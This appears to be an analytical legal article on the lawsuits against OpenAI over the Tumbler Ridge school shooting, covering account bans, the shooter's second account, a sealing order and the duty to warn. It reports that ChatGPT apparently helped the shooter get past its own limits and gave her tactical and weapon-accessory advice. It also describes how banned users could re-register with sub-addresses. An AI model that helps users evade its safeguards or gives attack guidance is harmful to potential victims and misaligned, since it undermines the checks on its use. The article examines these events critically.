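On 20 February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 (Kulkarni, 2026, *OpenAI had banned account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter*). Six days later, in the letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary wrote that the company had decided to "shut down" the account and that it "was banned". Altman also used the word "banned" in his April apology.

O'Leary and Altman both wrote about OpenAI banning an account, not the shooter herself. News reports did not make this distinction clearly. AP (2026), for example, described "a ban on her problematic use of the service".

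The word "evaded" seems to come from reporters too. AP wrote that, according to O'Leary, the shooter "somehow evaded systems" meant to stop banned users from creating new accounts. The same words appear in CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Neither outlet put them in quotation marks, and they are not in O'Leary's letter. She wrote that the shooter "had used a second ChatGPT account" despite OpenAI's system for detecting returning users. She also promised to strengthen the system to "better prevent attempts to evade our safeguards".

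Most readers would take that promise to mean that the shooter had evaded the safeguards, so the paraphrase was fair. But the plaintiffs' lawyers are attacking an implication of the letter more than a statement in it, and they would need another source to show that OpenAI used the word "evaded" about the shooter.

### The case against the word "banned"

The lawyers argue that closing the account, which they call a deactivation, blocked only an email address. They say the shooter could register again with a different address and did so under her real name, without meeting any obstacle. Dupré, in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*, quotes their conclusion that OpenAI "does not ban users for violent activity".

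OpenAI uses "deactivate" and "ban" for the same thing. Its help page *Why Was My OpenAI Account Deactivated?* explains that "account bans" follow violations of its policies. In a report published before the attack, OpenAI also wrote that "we ban accounts" when activity breaks the rules, according to MITSMR Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI therefore did not choose "ban" in February 2026 to make its treatment of the shooter sound tougher.

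But most people outside the company would expect a ban to apply to a person. When a football club bans a violent fan, it tries to keep the fan out of the stadium rather than just cancelling a season ticket. OpenAI described its own bans similarly in its April post on community safety, writing that it aims to "immediately revoke access to OpenAI's services", which "may include" disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts, and taking steps to stop new ones.

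The word "may" keeps this description from being false if OpenAI only disabled the shooter's account. But readers of the post would expect the company to try to keep out a user it had banned for violence, so "banned" gave the public the wrong idea if the company hardly tried. The lawyers themselves use the word loosely when they say, in a passage Dupré quotes, that the shooter created a new account "after being banned".

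### The support email

The lawyers' most damaging evidence is a reply from OpenAI's customer service. As Dupré quotes the reply, customer service told a user that they could register again with the same email address "once 30 days have passed since the deletion", or immediately with another address. It also explained how to create a sub-address, a variation on an existing address that delivers mail to the same inbox, and said that OpenAI's system would "recognize the sub-address as a new account".

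According to the complaint, OpenAI sent this reply to a user whose account it had deactivated, but the reply refers to "the deletion". OpenAI's help pages generally use "deleted" for accounts that users close themselves and "deactivated" for accounts the company closes. Advice on how to return would be routine for someone who had left by choice, but alarming for someone OpenAI had removed for planning violence.

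The reply closely resembles OpenAI's *Can you reactivate my deleted account?*, a help page for people who deleted their own accounts. In June 2026, that page advised them to wait 30 days or sign up immediately with a different email address or a sub-address, so the reply is probably a standard answer about deleted accounts. If the recipient had deleted the account, the reply is not evidence that OpenAI invites banned users back.

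If OpenAI had closed the recipient's account, customer service sent the wrong answer, perhaps without checking why the account was closed. That would be careless, and dangerous if violent users got the same answer, but it would not show that OpenAI had a policy of inviting them back.

There is some evidence that such mistakes happen. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI deactivated my account after I added $5,780 in credits*, a user complains that OpenAI "deleted/deactivated" the account and that a bot kept sending advice about signing up with another address or a sub-address. The bot's message first assumed that the user might have deleted the account. This is one customer's story, and the post does not suggest that violence was involved, but the plaintiffs need to show this kind of confusion.

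OpenAI's help pages made the confusion more likely. People see the same error message whether they deleted their account or OpenAI deactivated it. In June 2026, the page about deleted accounts said only that the message appears when users delete their own accounts, then explained how to sign up again. Someone OpenAI had removed for violence could easily have followed those instructions.

OpenAI later made the difference between deleted and deactivated accounts clearer. In July, OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted* said that people could reuse an email address after 30 days only if the old account was "fully deleted (not deactivated)". By September, the company had rewritten the page about deleted accounts as *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion*. The page now sends people with deactivated accounts to separate instructions and warns them that waiting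 30 days will not restore access. The rewrite suggests that the older page was confusing. But all these versions date from after the April suits, and the wording may have been different in June 2025, when the shooter lost her account.

### The Help Center article on deactivated accounts

The complaint also cites OpenAI's help page about deactivated accounts. As of June 2026, OpenAI listed violence among the reasons for closing an account and told users how to appeal if they thought it had made a mistake. The page's explanation of deactivations and its appeal instructions do not tell users to open a new account.

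The page also has a section called "How to Prevent Future Deactivations". The plaintiffs could argue that a person whom OpenAI had permanently excluded would have no future deactivations to prevent, but a user who wins an appeal could be deactivated again. In a similar section on a companion page about warnings, OpenAI advises people to use "clear and policy-compliant prompts" and keep up with changes to its rules. The section on deactivations is therefore probably about obeying the rules, and the page is weak evidence that OpenAI tells violent users to return.

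Duffy's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reported that a company spokesperson disputed the allegation when the families sued, saying that the email OpenAI sends to deactivated users contains no information about creating a new account. Another forum post, *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work*, quotes a notice that fits that description. The notice said OpenAI was deactivating the user's access because of policy violations, and it did not mention returning to the service.

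But the spokesperson was describing only the notice OpenAI sends when it closes an account, so this reply answers only part of the allegation. The lawyers quote a customer service message and, as Duffy reports, object to instructions on the company's website. OpenAI could send a proper notice and still give the same person bad advice when they asked for help.

This matters less to the shooter's own case than the lawyers suggest. They write that she "simply followed OpenAI's own instructions", but there is no public evidence that she contacted customer service or read the help pages. Many teenagers would know without instructions that they could try another email address.

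The remark about sub-addresses is the part of the email that most helps the plaintiffs, regardless of who received it. If OpenAI's system treated even a slight variation on an old address as a new customer, closing an account did little to stop the same person from registering again. That supports the claim that OpenAI blocked only an email address, though the company could still have looked for returning users after they signed up.

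### How OpenAI looks for returning users

O'Leary's letter gives the fullest public description of that search, but she did not explain what the detection system compares. The system might compare phone numbers, payment cards, devices or patterns of behaviour, or it might compare very little. In April the company told CNN it had already improved the system, according to Duffy.

The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that the safeguards "did not fail; they did not exist". OpenAI could disprove this by showing that the system had caught other violent users who returned before February 2026. If it had caught hardly anyone, the lawyers would have a good argument that the system O'Leary described did little in practice.

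O'Leary wrote in the present tense that OpenAI "has a system in place", but the phrase "despite this detection system" implies that the system was already running when the shooter came back. If OpenAI built it only after the shooter opened her second account, O'Leary gave the Canadian government a false impression.

If the second account used the shooter's real name, that would be strong evidence that the system was weak. Dupré wrote that OpenAI "appeared to admit" this in O'Leary's letter, but the letter is less clear. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the account after the shooter's name became public, which suggests that staff found it by searching for the name. But police could have given OpenAI an email address or phone number, or staff could have found the first account and traced the second through a shared device.

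If both accounts carried the shooter's name, OpenAI could easily have connected them. Matching names would produce too many false alarms for common names, but the shooter's surname is rare. OpenAI could have asked a reviewer to check whether the same person had returned, without closing the new account automatically. If she registered under her own name, "evade" would also overstate what she did to get around the ban.

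Keeping out every banned user would be much harder. A second account is not suspicious in itself, and OpenAI's rules for software developers allow one phone number to verify up to three accounts. The company already requires some users to prove their identity or age. Requiring this of everyone could catch more returning users, but OpenAI would have to collect identity documents from hundreds of millions of people because of a small number of dangerous ones. It would be more practical to ask for proof only when a new account resembled one that OpenAI had closed for violence-related use.

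Duffy reported that the plaintiffs want the court to order OpenAI to prevent people from creating new accounts after it closes their old ones for discussing violence. No company could guarantee that, but OpenAI could have made it harder for the shooter to return than it apparently was.

### When OpenAI found the second account

Bond reported that OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the shooting, but O'Leary did not give the date in her letter.

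Without the date on which OpenAI found the second account, it is unclear whether the company's first public statement withheld anything about it. On 20 February OpenAI told reporters that it had banned the shooter's account, but the public learned about the second account only from O'Leary's letter on 26 February. If OpenAI already knew on 20 February that the shooter had come back, it let people believe for six days that the ban had kept her off ChatGPT. But it may have found the account later that week, in which case it could not have mentioned it in the first statement.

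OpenAI probably knew about the second account. It was trying to reach the RCMP two days after the attack, so it had apparently connected the shooter to at least one account by then, and a search for her name may have turned up both. The police investigation gave the company a reasonable excuse for saying little. But the second account was important for judging what the June 2025 ban had achieved, and OpenAI could have mentioned it without revealing any conversations.

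Eby thought the second account raised more questions and hoped an investigation would answer them, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The public still doesn't know when the shooter opened that account, though the lawyers say she did so quickly. OpenAI had about eight months to notice her if she returned within days, but much less if she returned shortly before the attack. A later return would also make it harder for the plaintiffs to argue that the account helped her plan.

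### Altman's letter

Altman's apology became public on 24 April, about a month after he promised it to Eby and Darryl Krakowka, the mayor of Tumbler Ridge. Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), a local news site, published the full text.

Altman apologized for OpenAI's silence in June 2025, but he did not say that staying silent had broken the company's rules, that anyone had recommended otherwise, or that he had taken part in the decision. He also did not explain why OpenAI made it. A person can regret a decision because of its consequences and still believe it was reasonable at the time, so the apology does not show whether the company's explanation is true.

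Altman also did not mention the second account. He apologized for not reporting "the account that was banned in June", but not for failing to notice that the shooter had returned. The second account had been public knowledge for eight weeks by then, so the omission probably misled few people in Tumbler Ridge. But it let him describe the ban as if it had worked, when he could have known from OpenAI's letter that it had not.

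He promised to keep working with "all levels of government" to prevent similar tragedies but named no specific change. DW reported that Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". According to Fortune (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed that the letter was genuine and declined to add to it.

Treating an apology to grieving families as a full account of what happened would be unfair. Altman wrote that he had waited out of respect for the community, and details about detection systems might have seemed cold in his letter. But OpenAI declined to say more when reporters asked, less than a week before the April suits.

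### What OpenAI allegedly left out about safety

In paragraph 166 of the complaint, Gebala's lawyers list facts about safety that they say OpenAI did not disclose. This part of their case relies on omissions, so it doesn't require a false statement. Companies leave out most facts, so an omission matters mainly when the missing fact would change how people understand what the company said.

Someone who read that OpenAI had banned a user for violence would want to know whether that user could immediately open a new account. OpenAI's April post lists steps that a ban "may include" but does not explain how often the company takes them or how well they work.

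O'Leary's letter has a similar gap. She wrote that "we" had not identified credible and imminent planning. If some reviewers had judged the shooter a credible and imminent threat, "we" describes the company's final position and leaves out their disagreement. Canadian ministers had probably read about the disagreement in the press by then, so the omission is unlikely to have misled them. But the letter was meant to explain what had happened, and O'Leary neither confirmed nor denied the disagreement in it.

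### The memorandum with California

The complaint also relies on a document that OpenAI signed before the attack, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. It sets out the terms on which the attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation. The lawyers say that Altman signed it, but Renny Hwang, OpenAI's deputy general counsel, signed for the company. The mistake matters if they want to use the document to show that Altman personally made promises about safety.

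In the memorandum, OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The shooter was a teenager, and "others" could include the people she attacked, but the promise is so general that almost any safety work would satisfy it. The memorandum does not mention banned users or reports to police. The parties signed it four months after the June 2025 decision, so that decision can't have broken the agreement.

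Another promise is more relevant to the motive the plaintiffs allege. It requires the new corporation's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, regards this as the most important concession the states obtained. If the directors had known about the shooter's second account and ignored it to protect a future share price, they would have broken the promise. But the plaintiffs accuse executives rather than directors, and OpenAI says nobody at the company knew about the second account before the attack.

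Bonta's agreement not to object also depended on OpenAI having omitted no facts material to the review. The plaintiffs could ask whether the company told Bonta's office that it had found a user discussing gun violence and had decided not to report her. There is no public evidence either way. Bonta was reviewing a corporate restructuring, so one user's account may not have seemed relevant, though a large number of similar cases might have. The families can't easily rely on the agreement, because its terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general.

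### False, misleading or incomplete

The plaintiffs call OpenAI's statements lies, but the evidence supports different criticisms of different statements. A company can say something false, use wording that is literally true but misleading, or fail to disclose a fact that people needed. Whether any of these breaks California's law on deceptive business practices is a separate question.

| Statement or omission | How it looks on the public evidence |
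|---|---|
| OpenAI "banned" the account | Literally true, but misleading if OpenAI did little to keep the shooter out |
| The shooter "evaded" safeguards | A misleading word if she simply signed up again, but apparently the reporters' word |
| OpenAI had a system for detecting returning users | False if no working system existed when the shooter returned. Otherwise true, though the system failed |
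| The notice to deactivated users does not tell them how to return | Probably true, but it does not answer the complaint about customer service and the website |
| OpenAI did not mention the second account on 20 February | A failure to disclose if the company already knew about it |
| Altman's letter left out the second account and the staff recommendations | A failure to disclose, although the press had already reported both |
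| OpenAI promised California that it would continue to reduce risks | Too general to call false on this evidence |

The claim about the detection system is the most serious, because O'Leary made it to a government that was deciding whether to regulate OpenAI. It is also one of the easiest to check, because the company's records should show when it began using the system, how many people the system had caught, and whether it ever examined the shooter's second account.

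## The shooter's ChatGPT records and the dispute over sealing them

OpenAI says the shooter's messages showed no credible and imminent planning when it closed her first account. The messages are the best test of that claim. McIntyre reported that the shooter exchanged thousands of them with ChatGPT, but by early December 2026 the public had read only the fragments a magazine had printed. A federal judge has now ordered the release of most of the rest, against OpenAI's wishes.

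### What the messages can prove

A reviewer judging whether a threat was credible would look for signs that the user was serious, such as a real place as the target, access to weapons, or writing about the same subject day after day. A date or preparations already under way would suggest that the threat was also imminent. If the first account contains several of these signs, OpenAI's finding was probably unreasonable. The finding was defensible, despite the shooting that followed, if the shooter wrote mostly about vague or fictional violence.

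The dates of the messages matter as much as their content, because reviewers could judge only what the shooter had written by the time OpenAI closed her first account. Her later messages can show how ChatGPT treated her, and the earliest one on the second account should show roughly when she came back. But messages sent after the closure can't show that anyone missed a warning in June 2025.

The reviewers may not have read everything in the first account either. If it contained a frightening message that nobody opened, that would suggest a weak review process. It would be much worse for OpenAI if reviewers had read the message and managers had dismissed it.

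Hindsight also makes the messages hard to judge, because anyone who reads them now knows that their author killed eight people. A fairer test would give experienced threat assessors the first account's messages, mixed with those of flagged users who never hurt anyone, without telling them who wrote what. OpenAI's finding would look bad if most of them picked out the shooter as urgent, but the case would look like a hard one if they disagreed, as OpenAI's own staff reportedly did.

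The messages record what the shooter typed and what ChatGPT replied, not what employees wrote to each other about her, so they can't show why OpenAI's leaders decided as they did. They could still support the plaintiffs indirectly. The more obviously dangerous she looked, the harder it is to believe that anyone sincerely found no imminent threat. That would be a reason to look for another explanation, though not necessarily a fear of publicity.

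### The Mother Jones articles

The American magazine Mother Jones (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's software flagged "extensive activity" on the first account. On 24 September it published a much more detailed article by Mark Follman, which quoted what the magazine said were the shooter's conversations. The Tyee republished the article in November as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026).

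According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), Follman wrote that OpenAI closed the shooter's first account because she had asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios set in a famous, real shopping mall. After the shooter opened the second account, ChatGPT reportedly helped her get past its limits, and Follman reported that it also gave her tactical advice.

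A second *Mother Jones* article followed in November. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarized the article's claim that ChatGPT had advised the shooter about weapon accessories in the months before the attack.

The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) pointed out that Follman did not describe his sources in the September article. Readers therefore can't tell who supplied the conversations, or whether Follman saw the whole record or a selection. This matters because an OpenAI employee and a plaintiff's lawyer would probably have picked different passages. The November article relied on several unnamed sources.

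The quotations are probably genuine. The judge who later ruled on the records wrote that media coverage had already made many of the conversations public, and she probably wouldn't have written that if the magazine had invented them. But a few quotations can misrepresent thousands of messages, because journalists tend to print the most alarming ones.

### What reviewers could have seen

The most shocking passages in the September article seem to come from the second account, which the reviewers could not have seen because it did not exist when they made their decision:

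| Reported content | Account | Could reviewers have seen it in June 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios involving gun violence | First | Yes |
| Requests for advice about an attack on a real mall | First | Yes |
| ChatGPT's tactical advice | Apparently the second | Apparently not |
| Advice about weapon accessories | Unclear, but reportedly in the months before the attack | Probably not |
| The shooter's statement that she was a minor with mental health problems | Unclear | Possibly |

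The mall is the most important of these details for judging the June 2025 decision because, if Follman is right, the shooter had discussed a real target. The flagged conversations reportedly involved a target and guns, so of the three details O'Leary listed (the target, means and timing of an attack), the missing one was most likely the timing. That would fit OpenAI's statement that it saw nothing imminent, but it would also make the threat look more credible than the company's brief public statements suggested.

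However, people also set stories in real places. Tumbler Ridge has no famous mall, so a reviewer who knew roughly where the user lived might have taken an attack on a distant one for a fantasy. OpenAI can also argue that in June 2025 she had no plan to attack the school. That matters less, because a warning to the RCMP would have led officers to her whichever building she had mentioned.

Which account the replies came from also matters for Tim Marple's suggestion that OpenAI avoids reporting users when ChatGPT's replies would embarrass it. The replies that *Mother Jones* quoted are embarrassing, but if they all come from the second account, they can't have given OpenAI a reason not to report the shooter in June 2025.

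### Reactions to the September article

Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said the article had shocked her. She asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to create a "clearer pathway" to holding people and companies accountable for what AI does. But she said it was up to the RCMP whether to pursue charges against OpenAI. David Eby, who was campaigning in a provincial election, said criminal charges should follow if the reporting was accurate. Both had an interest in the matter, since the province had announced its lawsuit against OpenAI three days before the article appeared.

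Michael Shapray, a Vancouver lawyer, told The Canadian Press that a reformed law could cover recklessness, wilful blindness, or knowledge of what an AI program could do. Under such a law, a prosecutor would have to show what people at OpenAI knew or ignored. The chat records could show what information OpenAI had, but not which people there knew about it.

Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, called the account "horrifying" but would not discuss the conversations while the RCMP was investigating. His office said he had not previously known about the specific conversations in the article. Seven months after OpenAI explained itself to him in February, Solomon therefore still had no way to check the company's explanation against the shooter's words.

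OpenAI did not answer repeated requests for comment from The Canadian Press. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Follman was also still waiting for answers. Companies facing dozens of lawsuits often refuse to discuss the evidence, so this silence means little, though OpenAI did pass up a chance to say that the worst passages came after June 2025, if that is true.

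The police seem to have had better access. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the RCMP said investigators had used every available legal process to get information from digital platforms, and that every company they asked had complied. Clark did not name OpenAI, but O'Leary had already written that the company had given the second account to police.

### OpenAI's request to seal the records

OpenAI and Altman asked the San Francisco court to seal all the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Sealing lets the judge and the parties use a document but keeps it from the public, who can normally read what parties file in an American court.

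They gave three main reasons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). They argued that British Columbia's privacy law protected the shooter's information and that the RCMP was still investigating the attack. They also cited the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts companies from disclosing their users' electronic communications.

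The plaintiffs wanted the court to release the records with some passages blacked out. They asked the judge to withhold conversations that could help someone make explosives or other weapons, as well as possible sexual content involving a minor. British Columbia, one of the plaintiffs, opposed sealing the records.

The plaintiffs could propose specific redactions, so they evidently knew what the conversations contained. The dispute was therefore about whether the public would see the conversations. Even if they were sealed, the families' lawyers could still have used them to argue that OpenAI should have called the police.

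### The judge's order

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request on 3 December 2026. She held that the defendants had not given specific and compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual right to see court records. She wrote that a "blanket" request was "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already revealed so much of the material.

OpenAI's appeals to other people's interests did not persuade Corley. The RCMP had not asked her to seal anything. OpenAI's reference to British Columbia's privacy law was "vague", and the province itself wanted the records released. She noted that the requests had been pending for more than a month and nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest.

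Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The Act lets companies warn American authorities about emergencies that threaten life, but otherwise limits what they can disclose. If it covered ChatGPT, OpenAI could argue that the law discouraged it from reporting a user who did not seem to pose an immediate danger. Her finding makes that argument harder, although she was deciding only whether to seal the records.

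Corley accepted the plaintiffs' request to withhold the guidance on weapons but not their request about sexual content. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". If the shooter had written this on the first account, OpenAI's reviewers could have known she was a troubled teenager. That would have given them more reason to worry that a police visit would distress her, but also more reason to have somebody check on her.

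Corley ordered that the records be released on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. She gave the parties 14 days to meet about a "narrowly tailored proposal" for sealing those. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), published on 6 December, before the release was due, described the order as releasing the records with most redactions removed. Neither The News International nor The Canadian Press reported an appeal, though OpenAI could still ask a higher court to step in.

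Safety is a good reason to withhold the conversations about weapons, but they may be among the most useful for judging the June 2025 decision. A user who asks practical questions about weapons usually looks like a more serious threat than one who only describes violence. If the first account contains such questions, the public version will make the shooter look less dangerous than she did to the reviewers.

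### Does the request to seal support the concealment allegation?

Even before Corley ruled, Harrison Dupré (2026) accused OpenAI of hiding the conversations, in an article headlined *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*. OpenAI did not volunteer them and later went to court to keep them private, but a company can have ordinary reasons for doing that.

OpenAI has also fought to protect chat records in lawsuits unrelated to violence. News organizations suing it for copyright infringement in New York wanted a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected that the demand was disproportionate and that the court had given too little weight to its users' privacy. It lost that dispute too when a judge upheld the orders in January 2026, requiring it to hand over the conversations with identifying details removed, according to the National Law Review.

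OpenAI's privacy argument was stronger in New York, where the conversations belonged to millions of people unconnected to the case, than in San Francisco, where the user is dead and her conversations are central to the lawsuits. Still, the earlier dispute shows that OpenAI routinely resists disclosing chat records.

Other AI companies also ask courts to seal documents. In a lawsuit by authors against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the company's request to seal some documents, accepted partial redactions in two, and refused to seal four others (*Order re Motion to Seal*). Judges in that court are used to deciding such requests document by document, and losing one does not necessarily mean that a company behaved badly.

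OpenAI asked the judge to seal everything, even though the plaintiffs had shown that the dangerous material could be withheld and the rest released. It also relied heavily on the interests of police and people in British Columbia who had not asked for its help. This suggests that the company was at least partly protecting itself. It may also have worried that future jurors would read the worst passages out of context, or that another attacker would copy what was in them.

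OpenAI could have asked to seal only the second account and let the public read the messages that its reviewers had judged in June 2025. If those messages clearly supported its decision, publishing them would have been the easiest way to answer its critics. Not doing so is a slight sign that they don't. But defence lawyers are usually reluctant to release part of the evidence voluntarily, because it makes the rest harder to withhold.

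OpenAI is also fighting British Columbia's privacy commissioner over an order that covers the chatbot's interactions with the shooter, The Canadian Press reported in October. These disputes show that OpenAI is reluctant to give up information about this case, but they aren't evidence that it kept anything from the police after the attack. The RCMP's statement suggests the opposite.

The request to seal also fits poorly with the motive in the April complaints, because one user's messages can't reveal the total that OpenAI's leaders allegedly wanted to hide. A wish to hide a faulty product would explain the request better, since the messages can reveal how badly ChatGPT behaved. An executive who honestly misjudged the shooter in June 2025 would have as much reason to want ChatGPT's replies kept out of the news as one who had deliberately ignored a threat.

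## What the court must decide and where motive matters

The families could win much of their case without proving that OpenAI hid anything. Most of their claims depend on what the company did and whether the law required it to do more. Its leaders' reason for keeping quiet matters to only a few claims, though it could greatly increase the damages.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs must prove | Does concealment matter? |
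|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn the police | A legal duty to act, a careless failure to do so, and harm that a warning would probably have prevented | No |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI took on the job of protecting others, did it carelessly, and either increased the danger, took over somebody else's duty or led people to rely on it | No |
| Defective product | ChatGPT was unsafe and contributed to the attack | No |
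| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI knew of the wrongdoing and substantially helped it | Knowledge matters, motive does not |
| Misleading the public | Statements or omissions likely to deceive people, and a resulting loss of money or property | Partly, since knowledge matters for omissions |
| Punitive damages | Malice, oppression or fraud involving someone senior | Yes, as one way to prove malice |

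Relatives of the dead who claim wrongful death must also prove one of the first four claims, because wrongful death is not a separate kind of fault. The Canadian Press reported that Judge Corley regards ChatGPT's replies to the shooter as a central issue. A jury could decide that issue without hearing about a stock-market listing.

### California or British Columbia

Corley may first have to decide whether her court should hear the cases. Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, an American judge can dismiss a case that a foreign court could try more conveniently. If Corley dismissed these cases, the plaintiffs would have to file them again in Canada, because she can't transfer them there.

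OpenAI asked for this in dozens of motions that Weichel reported on 18 September. It argued that the shooting raises questions about policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools in British Columbia, and that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's general interest in regulating companies based there. It also said a British Columbia court could compel evidence more easily. Attempts to settle had already failed. Eby said OpenAI walked away from mediation, while Kwon said only that the company would "continue to engage in good faith", according to The Canadian Press.

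Three days after Weichel's report, the province filed its own suit in California, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI now has to argue, against the wishes of British Columbia's government, that the province's interests require a trial there. The company can fairly answer that plaintiffs often choose the court where they expect to win the most money. Its better argument is that Corley can't order Canadian doctors or police officers to come to San Francisco, and their evidence would help show whether a warning could have prevented the attack.

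The individual plaintiffs replied on 5 November. According to McIntyre, they pointed out that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was based in California, and argued that some families might recover little more than funeral costs in British Columbia. The province's wrongful death law compensates relatives mainly for financial losses, not grief, and parents seldom depend on a 12-year-old financially. California also lets parents recover for the loss of a child's love and companionship. Injured survivors would face a different limit in British Columbia, because Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering in 1978. The cap rises with inflation and does not apply to lost earnings or the cost of care.

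In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which arose from an air crash in Scotland, the US Supreme Court held that courts should not normally give much weight to foreign law being less favourable to the plaintiff, unless the foreign remedy is so inadequate that it amounts to no remedy at all. The families of murdered children could argue that recovering only funeral costs is close to having no remedy.

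They also have a helpful precedent in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Corley. In *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), the court revived a suit that indigenous Peruvians had brought against an oil company in Los Angeles, where the company was then based. The judges gave weight to the company's attempt to leave its home court, which OpenAI is also trying to do. In April 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss or pause another death case against OpenAI in favour of a parallel state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That dispute involved two American courts and a different legal test, so the ruling offers little guidance on moving a case to Canada.

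Moving the case to British Columbia would make the concealment allegation harder to investigate. There, a plaintiff suing a company can normally question only one of its representatives under oath before trial. In an American federal court, the families' lawyers could question Altman, Lehane, Kwon and the reviewers separately, unless the judge limited the questioning. The plaintiffs could still obtain evidence for a Canadian case, because American law allows a federal court to order people to give evidence for a foreign case, and Corley could require OpenAI to produce documents and witnesses as a condition of dismissal. But they would need extra applications to get evidence they could demand directly in the American case.

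Keeping the cases in California would not guarantee Californian damages either, because Corley would still have to decide which law applies to each disputed question. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), California's Supreme Court allowed a Mexican family to recover more than Mexican law permitted because Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian defendants. The families could similarly argue that British Columbia has no interest in protecting OpenAI. However, the crash in *Hurtado* happened in California, while the Tumbler Ridge victims died in Canada.

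### The duty to warn

On 29 October Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, made the plaintiffs' best-known argument for a duty to warn. According to McIntyre, he cited a California case about psychotherapists and argued that its reasoning should also apply to OpenAI because some people, including the shooter, used ChatGPT much as they would a therapist.

People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from somebody else's violence. Someone who overhears a threat in a bar, for example, generally doesn't have to tell the police. But a court can impose a duty if the defendant helped create the danger or had a "special relationship" with the attacker or the victim. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the leading case on therapists' duty to protect people their patients threaten.

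Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, and they did, but they released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her in October 1969.

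California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognizes, or by professional standards should recognize, that a patient poses a serious threat to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. The court accepted that this would intrude on confidential treatment, but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

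The facts resemble the plaintiffs' account of OpenAI in one respect: a superior stopped staff from taking a threat further. The therapist's duty did not depend on the superior's reasons. Likewise, a selfish motive would not give OpenAI a duty it otherwise lacked. If OpenAI did have a duty and carelessly failed to meet it, the company would not be excused because it made an honest mistake.

California later narrowed therapists' liability for failing to protect people from a patient's violence. Under section 43.92 of its Civil Code, a therapist is liable only if the patient communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim". The therapist can meet this duty to protect by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

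OpenAI replied in its 18 November motion that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. This is true, and it is a good answer if the duty covers only that profession. But section 43.92 limits therapists' liability and does not decide who else may have a duty. California's courts have recognized special relationships outside therapy. In 2018, for instance, the state's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence during classes and similar activities.

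A more serious weakness in Stacey's argument is that even an actual therapist might not have been liable for keeping quiet about what the shooter reportedly wrote in June 2025. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had threatened to kill an unspecified young child in his neighbourhood if he was released. Officials released him to his mother, and he killed a child within a day. California's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, the mother or local parents, because the threat was not aimed at an identifiable victim. The shooter reportedly discussed a mall, and the public record does not identify any person or school that she threatened on her first ChatGPT account.

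The plaintiffs can answer that warning parents across a neighbourhood would achieve little, whereas the RCMP could have visited one known house. That distinction is sensible, but the court in *Thompson* also rejected a duty to warn the police. The plaintiffs could also argue that the county, unlike OpenAI, was releasing an offender as part of a public policy of rehabilitation.

The comparison with a therapist also fits ChatGPT better than it fits the people who made the decision. A therapist has a duty because they treat the patient and learn about the danger through that treatment. The shooter may have confided in ChatGPT as if it were a therapist, but the reviewers were checking whether she had broken the company's rules. OpenAI could argue that the reviewers had no relationship with her, but that argument is harder to make because OpenAI both ran the chatbot and employed them.

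If Corley found a special relationship, she would still have to consider whether public policy weighs against a duty. California courts look at how foreseeable the harm was, how much a duty would burden the defendant and whether it would prevent future harm, among other factors. One factor is "moral blame", so the concealment allegation might help the plaintiffs a little. But courts apply these factors to a whole category of cases, such as those in which AI companies find violent users, not to one executive's conduct. The privacy of ordinary users and the number of false alarms would probably matter more than Altman's motives.

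### A duty that OpenAI may have taken on

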